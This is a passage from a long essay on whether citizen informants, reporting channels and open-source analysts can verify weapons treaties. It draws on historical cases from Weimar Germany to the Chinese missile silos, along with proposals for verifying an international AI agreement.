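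When the Allies did act, they relied on their inspectors. In June 1925 they sent Germany a note listing its violations and postponed their withdrawal from the Cologne area. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), the note was based on a report in which the control commission accused the Germans of obstruction and of secretly keeping surplus arms. By December 1926 the Allies wanted better relations, and within days of the revelations in *Vorwärts* they agreed to withdraw the inspectors.

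Publicity had more effect on voters. Scheidemann's speech helped to bring down the German government the next day. The German Foreign Office worried less about Allied ministers than about the French and Belgian public, who might press those ministers to make no more concessions. It often had prosecutors delay or drop treason cases, because a trial would draw attention to the accusation. The Ossietzky case bore out this concern when the *New York Evening Post* argued that the court's verdict had in effect confirmed that German civil aviation was a cover for military flying.

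The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* describes a secret naval programme, run by Walter Lohmann, whose true nature stayed hidden even after newspapers exposed some of its activities.

Melman thought the secret weapons programmes in Weimar Germany and Palestine could have failed if as many people there had been willing to report violations as in Evan's 1958 poll. The German record only partly supports him. More reports might have uncovered more weapons, but by 1926 the Allies lacked the will to act on what they knew, and more reports would not have changed that.

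### Palestine, where the neighbours kept the secret

In Palestine under British rule, the authorities wanted to act but few people would tell them anything. The Haganah, the Jewish underground army, made and smuggled weapons in breach of British law. Gershon Rivlin described this kind of work in another chapter of Melman's book. Drawing on Rivlin and Gumbel, Melman warned that if the public supported a secret weapons programme, doctors could treat its workers privately, and even radiation sickness might escape notice.

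Vining, a writer on small arms, describes an underground ammunition factory whose operators said the copper they imported was for lipstick tubes. Workers test-fired the ammunition when trains passed, to cover the noise. The public learned of the factory only in 1987, when a schoolteacher read a worker's diary. Israel had been independent for almost forty years by then, so people had kept the secret long after the British posed any danger.

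Smuggling was harder to hide because it brought the underground into contact with people who didn't share its loyalties. Hansard (1943) records the Jerusalem trials of two British deserters and three Jewish civilians, among them the secretary of a seamen's union and a taxi owner.

Melman also mentions an arms workshop, in a country he doesn't name, inside a leather tannery that smelled so foul that the inspecting officers never went in. He concluded that inspection teams should include several nationalities, since something that seems normal to one may look odd to another. People living nearby could presumably have told the inspectors about the workshop, if they had wanted to.

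Most Jews in Palestine would have seen informing the British as helping a foreign ruler against their own community. Citizens may see reporting to a treaty inspectorate the same way if they think the treaty was forced on their country, as many Germans did after 1919. The cooperation Melman hoped for depends on people accepting the treaty as their own.

### Two insiders who went to the press

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona. By his account, only around 150 of its 2,700 employees could enter the underground plant that produced plutonium for weapons. He secretly photographed the plant before he left his job in 1985, and took the pictures to the *Sunday Times* in London the next year. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and study the photographs before it published his story in October 1986. The scientists concluded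 that Israel might have enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

By the time the story appeared, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and shipped him to Israel. In 1988 a court sentenced him to eighteen years for treason and espionage after a closed trial, and he spent more than eleven of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004 the government has barred him from leaving the country. No international inspectors went to inspect the plant he had described.

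Vil Mirzayanov fared better, partly because Russia was opening up. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons, and his later duties included hiding its work from foreign intelligence. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in the newspaper *Moscow News* that the institute had developed a powerful new nerve agent while the country's leaders were promising chemical disarmament. Security officers arrested him the next month for disclosing state secrets. Scientists and human rights groups abroad supported him, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994.

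Foreign attention protected Mirzayanov, but governments were slow to use what he had told them. The agents he wrote about are now known as Novichok agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in January 1993, lists chemicals that its members must declare. Members added Novichok agents to those lists only in 2019, the year after somebody used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Governments delayed partly because they didn't want to publicise the recipes.

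### The disputed tip about Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran named two secret nuclear sites, Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. The council is the political wing of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an exiled opposition group that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. The council called Natanz a fuel plant, and outside analysts later used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment site.

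This time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, followed up by visiting Natanz in February 2003. In the months after, it found that Iran had for years failed to declare nuclear material and experiments at other sites. Because the public claim named a place, inspectors could easily check it, and governments found it hard to ignore even though many distrusted the group that made it.

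The council said its information came from supporters inside Iran. Several journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence discovered the site and gave the information to the council to make it public without revealing its origin. American intelligence also seems to have been watching Natanz before the press conference. The council denies acting for anyone else, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

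Natanz is the clearest success for citizen reporting on record if the council is right, but the journalists' account would mean that a government used citizens as cover for its own spying. The inspectors didn't need to settle this, because they could visit the site and check. But the uncertainty hurts genuine informants, since an accused government can plausibly dismiss the next one as a foreign agent. It also doesn't help them that some of the council's later claims about secret sites did not hold up.

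### Fourteen years of Soviet silence

When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, was already expanding a secret programme to make the weapons the treaty banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Its former deputy head, Ken Alibek, estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff and that about as many again worked on the programme for the armed forces and other ministries.

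The first senior scientist known to have told the outside world about the programme was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989, fourteen years after the treaty took effect. Even at Grimes's lowest leak rate, a secret shared by 30,000 people would have about an 80 per cent chance of exposure in that time.

The employees' silence is less surprising than their number suggests. Biopreparat also did legitimate research on vaccines and medicines, and many employees knew only their own part of the work. The security service vetted those who knew more and decided who could travel. Alibek has said he believed the Americans were cheating too, so he saw his work as defence, much as Rotblat had when he began work on the atomic bomb.

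In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the Russian émigré press within months, and the American government demanded an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk hid tissue samples and autopsy notes from the security service, but they had no safe way to send them to anyone. In the early 1990s, the samples helped to show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

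It's also unclear who could have acted on it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and a formal complaint would have gone to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After Pasechnik's defection, the British and American governments raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and eventually obtained visits to four sites in January 1991, but the hosts kept the visitors from much of what they wanted to see. Official acknowledgement of the programme came only in 1992, from President Boris Yeltsin. Pasechnik settled in England, beyond the reach of Soviet law.

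### South Africa's bombs

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and had begun a seventh before President F. W. de Klerk, soon after taking office in 1989, ordered them dismantled. The public learned of them only in March 1993, when he told parliament. By the end of the programme, about 300 people were working on the weapons at Armscor, the state arms company, and none of them is known to have publicly revealed the programme before de Klerk did.

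Other countries strongly suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned the site under international pressure. At least two South Africans passed on nuclear information. Renfrew Christie, an academic, gave research on the country's energy and nuclear plans to the African National Congress and spent seven years in prison. Dieter Gerhardt, a naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, received a life sentence in 1983. Neither had built the bombs, and both helped an enemy of the government, so they resemble ordinary spies more than the citizen reporters Melman had in mind.

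The programme had many advantages that Melman's missile builders would have lacked. It was small, its staff were carefully vetted, and their government told them the country was under siege. They also had a strong career incentive to keep quiet, since anyone who lost his clearance lost his profession.

These insiders would probably never have reported the programme against the government's wishes, but once the government wanted them to talk, they helped to prove that it was over. De Klerk had ordered the weapons designs and many of the records destroyed. IAEA inspectors checking that no bombs remained could interview former staff as well as compare the surviving records with the stock of uranium.

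### Why the cases give no reporting rate

The cases differ in whether there was a treaty violation to report at all.

| Case | Did the secret work break a treaty in force? | Was there an international body to tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany | Yes | Yes, until 1927 |
| Palestine | No, only British law | No |
| Israel, 1986 | No, Israel hadn't joined the nuclear treaty | None with authority over Dimona |
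| Russia, 1992 | No, the chemical treaty wasn't yet open for signature | Not yet |
| Iran, 2002 | Not by building Natanz, but through undeclared material elsewhere | Yes, the IAEA |
| Soviet Union | Yes | No inspectorate |
| South Africa | No, it joined the nuclear treaty after dismantling the bombs | None for the weapons work |

Of these cases, only Germany and Iran had both a violation and inspectors who could receive a report. Neither country's law required citizens to report violations to those inspectors or protected them if they did, and German judges told citizens not to. The cases therefore can't show how many people would report under the conditions that Melman and Rotblat proposed.

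Even without that problem, they would be a poor basis for estimating how often people report. Like Grimes's three cases, they include only secrets that came out, and the number of people who could have spoken is uncertain. Vanunu was 0.7 per cent of those who might have reported if the group is the roughly 150 people with access to the underground plant, or 0.04 per cent if it is the 2,700 employees. Nobody knows how many of the 30,000 people at Biopreparat understood what they were working on.

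Vanunu, Pasechnik and Mirzayanov each spoke out after leaving their job or their country. Vanunu had left both, Pasechnik waited for a trip abroad, and Mirzayanov had lost his post over an earlier article before he wrote the one that led to his arrest. An inspectorate might therefore hear more from former employees and from scientists attending foreign conferences than from current staff who have not left the country. A government that understood this would stop its weapons scientists from travelling abroad and monitor those who had retired, as the Soviet Union largely did.

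## Sending a report and checking whether it is true

To hear from people while they are still working on a secret programme, an inspectorate needs a channel they can use without their employer or the police noticing. It also has to find out which reports are true, if possible without exposing the people who sent them.

### Post, offices and online forms

Portnoy wanted a channel that the inspectorate could test constantly, and he chose the post because Melman's test letters made that easy. If a government removes one letter in a hundred at random and the inspectorate sends itself 300 test letters, the chance that at least one disappears is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Portnoy thought other countries could impose sanctions if test letters disappeared.

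But a government that knows who works at its secret plant can open only those people's letters and deliver everything else, including the test letters. The tests would then suggest that the post was reliable, even though it wasn't for the people with something to report. An engineer might get round this by posting an unsigned letter in another town, as long as nobody followed him there.

At a walk-in office of the kind Szilard proposed, staff can question an informant on the spot, and he knows that his report has arrived. But the police can photograph everyone who goes in. They could do the same at Bohn's telephone offices, even if callers didn't give their names. According to Portnoy, Galtung wanted scientists to design a free radio set for every household that could send and receive on the inspectorate's wavelength. If everyone has a set, owning one doesn't mark anyone as an informant,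 but the police may be able to trace the signal when somebody uses it.

Online submission is the obvious replacement for the post. Encryption hides what a message says, and Tor, a network that passes traffic through several computers, can hide who is contacting whom. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools were not designed for people who may be under video surveillance or whose computers may contain a hidden back door. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think Tor could still work for employees who are not closely watched. That might include a builder or a supplier's clerk, but probably not the researchers at the centre of a secret project.

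### Private meetings that everyone attends

Portnoy mentions an early suggestion that the inspectorate should regularly question prominent scientists and engineers. They wouldn't have to volunteer, so attending an interview wouldn't look suspicious. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for AI agreements. A government would have to periodically send relevant employees to a building the inspectors had secured, perhaps a small office near the company's own, where each would talk to an inspector in private. All visits would last the same length of time, so nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed.

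Suppose 500 employees attend each quarter and one of them reports a violation. The employer would have 500 suspects. If employees had to report at a walk-in office instead, a camera outside might have recorded only three people.

The meetings needn't take much of the inspectors' time. Four 20-minute visits a year for 500 people add up to about 670 hours, or a third of one interviewer's working year. Larger suppliers, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business AWS, have around 100,000 staff each, so the same schedule would occupy about 67 full-time interviewers per company. Baker and colleagues consider it impractical to send everyone from such companies and would mostly limit the visits to the most relevant employees, at the risk of leaving out someone who knows something important. Besides researchers, people with useful knowledge could include those who build and guard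 data centres, supply chips or electricity, and handle purchasing or legal work.

Companies would worry about their trade secrets. Under the proposal, an employee would be allowed to describe a suspected violation in general terms and tell inspectors where to look, but not to hand over models, data or code. Both sides would agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask, and the company could ask its staff whether an inspector had pressed them for more. The drawback is that the company could also ask employees how they answered the inspector.

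The visits could also alert employees to violations they hadn't noticed, which would increase the number of people able to report. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read what their employer has declared about their work on a computer in a guarded room. Representatives of the company and the inspectorate would be present but unable to see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors would take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the files, to confirm that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere. An engineer who believed he was working on a permitted model might discover that his employer had declared it as something else.

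A cheating government might leave people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could look for missing researchers in publications and on social media, and check whether visitors knew what their job required and whether the number of staff was normal for the work. Impostors would know about the deception and could report it themselves. But Baker and colleagues accept that a government might divide up the work so thoroughly, and choose its staff so carefully, that everyone involved would lie. An undeclared laboratory wouldn't send anyone to the meetings, so the inspectorate would still need other channels.

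### Ready to use, but unproven

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification: whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence, and three that rely on technology in or around AI chips. They call whistleblower programmes relatively simple, precedented and "implementation-ready", while the chip-based layers still need substantial research. But they consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

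In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as high and estimate that they need less than a year. Their short entry calls for protection such as guaranteed asylum, and for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, but gives no design for such a channel. They rate interviews with AI staff the same way, provided the interviews take place somewhere neutral with guarantees of privacy and safety.

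Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues, and think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Their feasibility rating isn't evidence of this, because they give the same rating to companies reporting their own test results without any outside check, which they say provides very little confidence on its own. The two papers' assessments aren't independent, because the only earlier work Scher and Thiergart list for whistleblower programmes is the then-unpublished paper by Baker and colleagues. Both papers rely on existing literature and conversations with experts, not on tests of a programme.

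"Ready" also refers only to the technology. Governments would still have to agree to send their AI researchers to private meetings with foreign inspectors, and Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will for an agreement.

Baker and colleagues were considering large projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Published papers on such projects list from 287 contributors, for OpenAI's GPT-4, to 1,254, for Google DeepMind's Gemini. A restricted research project could have a much smaller staff, and automation could shrink it further. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments might require companies to train automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company that wanted to cheat would then need somebody to remove this training, and that person could also report the company.

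### A thousand reports, five of them genuine

A channel that is safe and easy to use will also attract false reports. Some will be honest mistakes, and others will come from people who have a grudge, enjoy a hoax or hope for a reward. A government that is cheating might also send many false reports, and Rotblat thought it might do so to discredit the whole system. He compared the problem to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which he said communities were learning to deal with, but he admitted that how to check reports needed more study.

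In an example with invented numbers, an inspectorate receives 1,000 reports in a year, of which five are genuine. A quick first screen checks whether each report names a place, fits the known facts and contains details that an outsider wouldn't know. It passes 80 per cent of the genuine reports and 5 per cent of the false ones. Analysts then examine the remaining reports more thoroughly and pass 90 per cent of the genuine ones and 2 per cent of the false ones.

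| Stage | Genuine reports left | False reports left | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| After the first screen | 4 | About 50 | 7% |
| After the second check | 3.6 | About 1 | 78% |

Over nine-tenths of the 54 reports that pass the first screen are false, even though it rejects 95 per cent of false reports, because so many false reports were sent in. The second check makes the list worth acting on, but it only works this well if it uses different information from the first screen. If analysts look at the same satellite picture twice, they will probably make the same mistake again.

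The two checks also reject 28 per cent of the genuine reports on average. This is a serious problem if only one person reports a violation. But if all five genuine reports concern the same violation, and each has an independent 72 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 99.8 per cent. Rotblat similarly wrote that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation and stop a violation.

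Suppose the violator adds 9,000 false reports of ordinary quality. About 504 reports then pass the first screen instead of 54. If the second check takes an analyst ten working days per report, the work grows from roughly two and a half analyst-years to 23. Even if the inspectorate has enough analysts for that, its final list now contains 3.6 genuine reports and ten false ones, so only about a quarter are genuine. With a fixed number of analysts, the genuine reports would also wait much longer to be read, and that delay may be all the violator wants.

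Honest mistakes are easier to reduce. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office should advise people who aren't sure they have reasonable grounds for a report. They also want the office to have enough staff to process tips properly, partly because people are more likely to send tips if the office handles them well.

### Portnoy's three steps

Portnoy looked for an institution that already handled large numbers of complaints against governments, and found the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received over 4,600 applications since 1953. The Commission rejected about 4,400 of them, or 95 per cent, without asking the accused government to comment, and about 150 more after hearing from the government. Of the 53 that remained, it combined 39 that raised the same issue. About 18 cases, or roughly one for every 250 applications, went to the European Court of Human Rights or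 the Committee of Ministers.

Portnoy proposed a similar procedure for reports of treaty violations:

1. A rival government compares the report with what it knows from satellites, spies and other intelligence. He hoped that most reports would go no further.
2. If there are grounds for serious concern, the accused government sees the report and has to explain itself. It can submit documents, and if necessary it allows an inspection.
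3. If it can't or won't show that it has kept the treaty, or put right a violation it has admitted, the other parties apply sanctions.

The Commission's record shows that an international body can handle thousands of complaints without starting thousands of disputes, but not that it can tell true reports of secret weapons from false ones. The Commission could presumably reject many applications from the papers alone, because they didn't describe a breach of the human rights convention. A report that a factory is making forbidden parts does describe a violation, and the papers can't show whether it is true.

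Showing a report to the accused government is dangerous for the informant. If only six people know about a hidden workshop and the government reads a description of it, the security service has six people to question. The government also learns what to hide before anyone inspects the site. An inspectorate could reduce both risks by asking a vague question, such as what a certain building is for, without revealing that it has received a report.

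### Letting a rival government screen the reports

Portnoy assigned the first step to a rival because a rival has the means and the motive to look for violations. He expected governments to object that the reports might reveal legitimate military secrets. They might also say that a rival who judged their compliance and could insist on inspections would cause endless disputes.

He thought that satellites and missile submarines had made much traditional secrecy obsolete. He also thought that countries that had freely joined a treaty would want to preserve it, so they wouldn't demand unreasonable proof from each other. He cited a study of arms treaties between the world wars, which found that countries violated the treaties that others had imposed on them but mostly kept the ones they had negotiated. Still, he conceded that international politics often isn't so logical. One government might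 be sure that only an inspection could settle the matter, while the other was sure the inspectors were coming to spy.

Rival screening would also tend to throw out the most useful reports. Satellites can confirm a report of a new missile silo, but the rival might have found the silo anyway. Citizens could add most by reporting forbidden research, but satellites can't confirm that a team in an ordinary office is doing it, so a rival that drops unconfirmed reports would drop those. A lack of confirmation should count against a report only if the rival's intelligence would probably have detected a real violation.

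The rival might also misuse its position. It could pretend to have confirmed a false report to get inspectors into a military site. It could ignore a true one to protect a spy, or to preserve good relations, much as the Allies tolerated violations in Weimar Germany. And an engineer who might write to a neutral inspectorate may refuse to help his country's main adversary.

Baker and colleagues think states would find a neutral body easier to trust, but that it could take longer to set up and wouldn't have a major power's intelligence. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

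Under *Article X* of the draft AI treaty, governments would share intelligence with the treaty's agency. A division of the agency would receive both this intelligence and individuals' reports, so it could compare the two without passing an informant's report to a rival. But the division would see only the intelligence governments chose to share, and they may hold back whatever could reveal their own sources.

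### Whether to accept anonymous reports

Rotblat wanted the inspectorate to ignore anonymous reports. It would first check whether the sender was acting in good faith, and might punish people who had deliberately lied. More recent proposals would accept anonymous reports. Beri and Baker recommend letting people send them through a lawyer or an online platform, and *Article X* would require reporting channels to be secure, confidential and "optionally anonymous".

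Rotblat's rule that informants must give their names and risk a penalty for false reports would probably discourage pranksters. It would do less to stop a government from flooding the system, since a government can order employees to send false reports under their own names and then not punish them. The rule would also exclude genuine informants who are too frightened to identify themselves. Nobody knows how many, because Beri and Baker's famous cases are a poor guide to people who want to stay unknown.

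Anonymous reports are harder to check. The inspectorate can't easily ask the sender another question or find out whether he had access to what he describes. It also can't tell whether ten similar reports come from ten people or from one, so it shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation. The sender's lawyer can solve part of the problem by passing on questions and confirming where the sender works. An online mailbox that the sender reopens with a code would at least let the inspectorate ask further questions.

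How much the sender's name matters depends on what the report claims. If an anonymous letter gives the address of a building full of undeclared AI chips, inspectors can check the building without knowing the sender, much as they checked the disputed tip about Natanz. But if a letter claims that a permitted research project has a forbidden purpose, the building may contain nothing unusual, and the inspectorate needs to know whether the sender was in a position to understand the project. It could sensibly accept anonymous reports as leads and require supporting evidence before acting on them.

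In many cases the informant mainly needs to hide his name from his own government, and can let the inspectorate know it. Baker and colleagues propose private meetings that would make this possible. The inspectors would know who had spoken to them and could check his background, as Rotblat wanted, while his employer would know only that he had attended like everyone else. He would have to trust the inspectorate's staff. Article X allows them to reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, and it makes unauthorised disclosure a treaty violation. Those rules would give the staff a reason to be careful, but they wouldn't undo the harm if an informant's name leaked.

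### From a report to a challenge inspection

Many plausible reports will remain ambiguous even after careful checking. Baker and colleagues list several steps an inspectorate could take before accusing anyone. It could ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission where the parties discuss such matters. If the answer didn't settle the question, it could study the suspected organisation more closely by interviewing more of its staff or checking more of its computers. It could then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows.

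In extreme cases, the inspectorate could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. This would prevent a violation from continuing on declared clusters, but it could be very expensive. Rivals would also have a reason to invent reports, because a convincing lie could stop a competitor's work for weeks.

Under *Article X*, credible information about dangerous AI activities can lead to a challenge inspection. A member government can request one, or the agency can bring the matter before its Executive Council on the basis of its own analysis. The Council can ask for more information, drop the matter or propose an inspection, which a majority of its members must approve. An informant therefore doesn't need a government to take up his case, but he does need most of the Council to find his report persuasive. The agency would have to tell Council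 members enough to convince them without revealing his identity.

Once the agency calls for an inspection, the country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials from the agency or a member government may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This should make it hard to remove racks of AI chips if the officials arrive quickly. It would do much less to protect evidence of forbidden research, because staff could delete files or send them elsewhere without leaving the building.

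Both the inspected country and the government that called for the inspection must approve the inspectors. To prevent last-minute arguments, the agency would work with governments to keep lists of approved people. The draft doesn't specify who would give the second approval if the inspection resulted from the agency's own analysis rather than a government's request. This could easily happen when the information came from a citizen.

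Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If all the reports in the invented example concerned one country, the 4.6 that passed both checks would be well within the limit. If the agency skipped the second check and chose 20 of the 54 remaining reports at random, it would expect to inspect only one or two of the four genuine cases.

A violator could also try to use up the limit with false reports about harmless sites on its own territory. At the screening rates in the example, it would need about 15,000 extra reports of ordinary quality. But a government knows what a real secret programme looks like, so it could forge much better ones. If half of these passed the first screen and a fifth of that half passed the second check, about 150 would be enough. The Council could respond by raising the limit, which takes only a majority vote.

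## Public observers with satellite images and online data

After about 2010, arms control writers began to use "societal verification" for open-source analysis by people outside the country being monitored, a practice Rotblat had barely discussed. These analysts run little personal risk and don't have to be disloyal to anyone.

### What Gottemoeller proposed

Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons for the US State Department, took up Rotblat's term in a 2012 speech. She shared his view that a complete nuclear ban would need more than technical inspection, and she thought the internet had brought his idea closer to reality. She had three suggestions:

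- A government could invite a "public verification challenge", in which its own citizens used their phones to help show that it wasn't hiding missiles in the woods or a reactor in the desert.
- Tablet computers contain motion sensors, so an app could link thousands of them into a network that noticed when the ground shook from a nuclear test.
- Analysts could search Twitter for signs of a violation, such as strange discharges from a chemical plant or unusual activity at a missile factory.

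The challenge has the same weakness as Szilard's game with hidden bombs: it works only if the government wants to be believed. Gottemoeller expected it to need international supervision and wasn't sure it would work for caves and underground sites. The tablets would add little, because professional seismometers already detect nuclear tests from far away. Searching social media seems more useful, but a government can block the platforms or frighten people out of posting. Gottemoeller warned that open information might not remain available, and she wanted it to supplement existing verification, not replace it.

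Little came of Gottemoeller's three suggestions inside government, and none has become part of an arms control treaty. The State Department ran a public contest for ideas on how crowds could support arms control, and in 2013 it gave first prize to Lovely Umayam, a graduate student, for a website that taught people about nuclear issues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, studied the subject at more length in *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), which also treated public information as a supplement to official methods.

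Independent analysts were meanwhile monitoring states' weapons without waiting for a treaty. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* traces their methods to the 1980s, when American researchers began to publish handbooks on the nuclear powers' arsenals. In the early 1990s, sellers in the United States and Russia began offering spy satellite images. The unfounded American and British claims about Iraqi weapons a decade later gave analysts another reason to check for themselves. Most of these analysts are Americans and Western Europeans studying foreign governments, whereas Rotblat wanted citizens to hold their own governments to account.

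### Ten red balloons

Gottemoeller's best evidence that a crowd can find things quickly was a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in December 2009. DARPA moored ten red weather balloons at visible spots around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. More than 4,300 teams took part, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

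The MIT team promised $2,000 to the first person who reported each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, and $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, with the amount halving at each further step. The payments for one balloon came to less than $4,000 however long the chain was, so the prize would cover all ten. People who lived far from any balloon could still earn money by passing the message on.

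The money and the competition also produced false sightings. By the team's later account, it received over 200 reports, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some false reports were mistakes, and others came from pranksters or rivals who wanted to slow the team down, some of whom doctored photographs. To check the reports, the team looked for several unrelated sightings at the same place, compared the sender's internet address with the supposed location, and looked in photographs for the DARPA official who stood by each real balloon.

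An inspectorate would have a harder job than finding DARPA's balloons. The balloons were in plain sight, nobody risked prison by reporting one, and DARPA already knew where they were. MIT's payment scheme also relied on a record of who had recruited whom. If people were reporting a secret weapons plant, the security service could use such a record to identify them.

### Finding the silos near Yumen

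Most open-source analysts work in small groups and don't ask the public for sightings. They start with a question, obtain pictures, compare them with public records, look for independent evidence and publish the result. Two analysts used this method in 2021 to find a large field of missile silos near the Chinese city of Yumen.

The Pentagon had said since 2018 that China seemed to be considering silos for a new intercontinental missile, the DF-41. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and Decker Eveleth, a former fellow there, had been compiling a public list of China's missile units. The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021) reports that they spent weeks searching pictures of the country's north-west for places where China might be building silos.

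*Chinese ICBM Silos* explains how Lewis and Eveleth knew what to look for. At a known missile training area, China had put distinctive dome-like shelters over silos under construction, and parts of a silo had been visible outside one of them. Eveleth found about 120 similar shelters near Yumen, roughly 3 km apart. Some pictures showed a round pit where there was no shelter yet. Trenches, presumably for cables, connected each of several possible control centres to ten silos.

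A sharp commercial image covers about 30 square miles, so photographing the whole field, which covers about 700, would take more than 20 images even if its location were known. The analysts used coarser images from the company Planet, which photographs the area almost daily. Each pixel covers about 3 metres, which is enough to show a shelter.

Lewis also examined a year of radar images of the area, according to SpaceNews. They contained man-made objects in the desert, which Google Earth showed were wind turbines. With the radar images alone, the turbines could easily have been mistaken for something else.

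The first published details weren't perfect. The newspaper counted 119 sites and the analysts counted 120. Lewis and Eveleth also said that construction began after February 2021, but later found they had overlooked some work from March 2020. They could correct the date because the earlier satellite images were still available, and anyone else could have done the same.

Other evidence soon supported the main finding. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which tracks nuclear arsenals, announced a second silo field near Hami that July, and other analysts found a third. In 2022, the head of US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that commercial imagery had revealed three fields with about 120 silos each. FAS puts the total slightly lower, at up to 320.

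The American government probably already knew about China's missile silos. The Washington Examiner's *Why isn't the government telling us about Chinese nuclear weapons?* quotes Strategic Command's comment that the public had "discovered what we have been saying all along". But according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*, all the recent public evidence of the silos came from outside government. Such evidence is valuable to countries without spy satellites, which would otherwise have to rely on American claims. Under a treaty, it would also let a government raise a suspicion without revealing what its own satellites can see.

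No treaty limited China's silos, so the military build-up the analysts had found was not a violation. They also could not tell what the silos would hold. Lewis leaned towards the view that China was planning a "shell game", in which it would move a few missiles among many silos, while Eveleth was undecided. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* calculated that filling the silos at Yumen and Hami with single-warhead missiles could raise the number of warheads on China's intercontinental missiles from about 185 to 415. With three warheads per missile, the total could exceed 875.

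In December 2025 the Pentagon said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team at FAS had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite pictures to confirm this, and that the Pentagon may have relied on spies or intercepted communications. The Pentagon's report also mentions silo lids that malfunctioned because of corruption in procurement. A maintenance engineer would know about a faulty lid that satellite pictures probably wouldn't reveal.

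### The claim of 3,000 warheads

Ten years earlier, a much larger project had reached a badly wrong conclusion about the same arsenal. It began after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, when the chairman of a Pentagon advisory panel wondered whether collapsed hills there had contained nuclear weapons. He asked Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon strategist who taught at Georgetown University, to find out, and Karber enlisted his students.

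The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets* (2011) describes how about two dozen students studied China's missile tunnels over three years. They scanned and translated military texts, studied satellite images and built a searchable database of 1.4 million words. They also used blogs and two television dramas about missile troops. By combining these sources, they worked out where several tunnel complexes were and roughly what missiles each contained. In December 2009, the Chinese military confirmed that it had been digging tunnels, and state television put their length at over 3,000 miles.

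The mistake was inferring the number of warheads from the length of the tunnels. In WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), Karber explained that Chinese writings recommended about a mile between missiles in a tunnel. At that spacing, 3,000 miles of tunnel would have room for about 3,000 missiles, but the number actually there may be far smaller. A government might dig long tunnels because it has few missiles and wants to keep moving them. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that better protection could reduce the number of warheads China thought it needed.

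Karber insisted that he didn't know how many warheads China had, but he argued in his 363-page study that there could be as many as 3,000. The figure reached senior Pentagon officials and prompted a congressional hearing before he released the study. A later summary, CISAC's *Meet the Nuclear Sleuths Shaking Up U.S. Spycraft*, says the students concluded that the tunnels were "probably" hiding 3,000 weapons, a stronger claim than Karber made in public.

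The best argument against the figure of 3,000 warheads was that China lacked the plutonium. Lewis, who later helped find the Yumen silos, made this argument in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). Leaked American government estimates put China's military production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes, and he assumed that each warhead used 4 to 8 kg. Even at 4 kg each, 2.8 tonnes would make only 700 warheads, and 3,000 would need at least 12 tonnes. Karber correctly replied that such estimates relied on the assumptions that China had stopped production in 1991 and had never diverted plutonium from civilian reactors, but he offered no evidence that these were false. Zhang, in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*, also concluded that China had a few hundred weapons. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s in 2024, after years of rapid growth.

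Karber also pointed to a figure of 2,350 warheads in a Chinese online encyclopedia. Lewis and Kulacki traced that number back through its sources:

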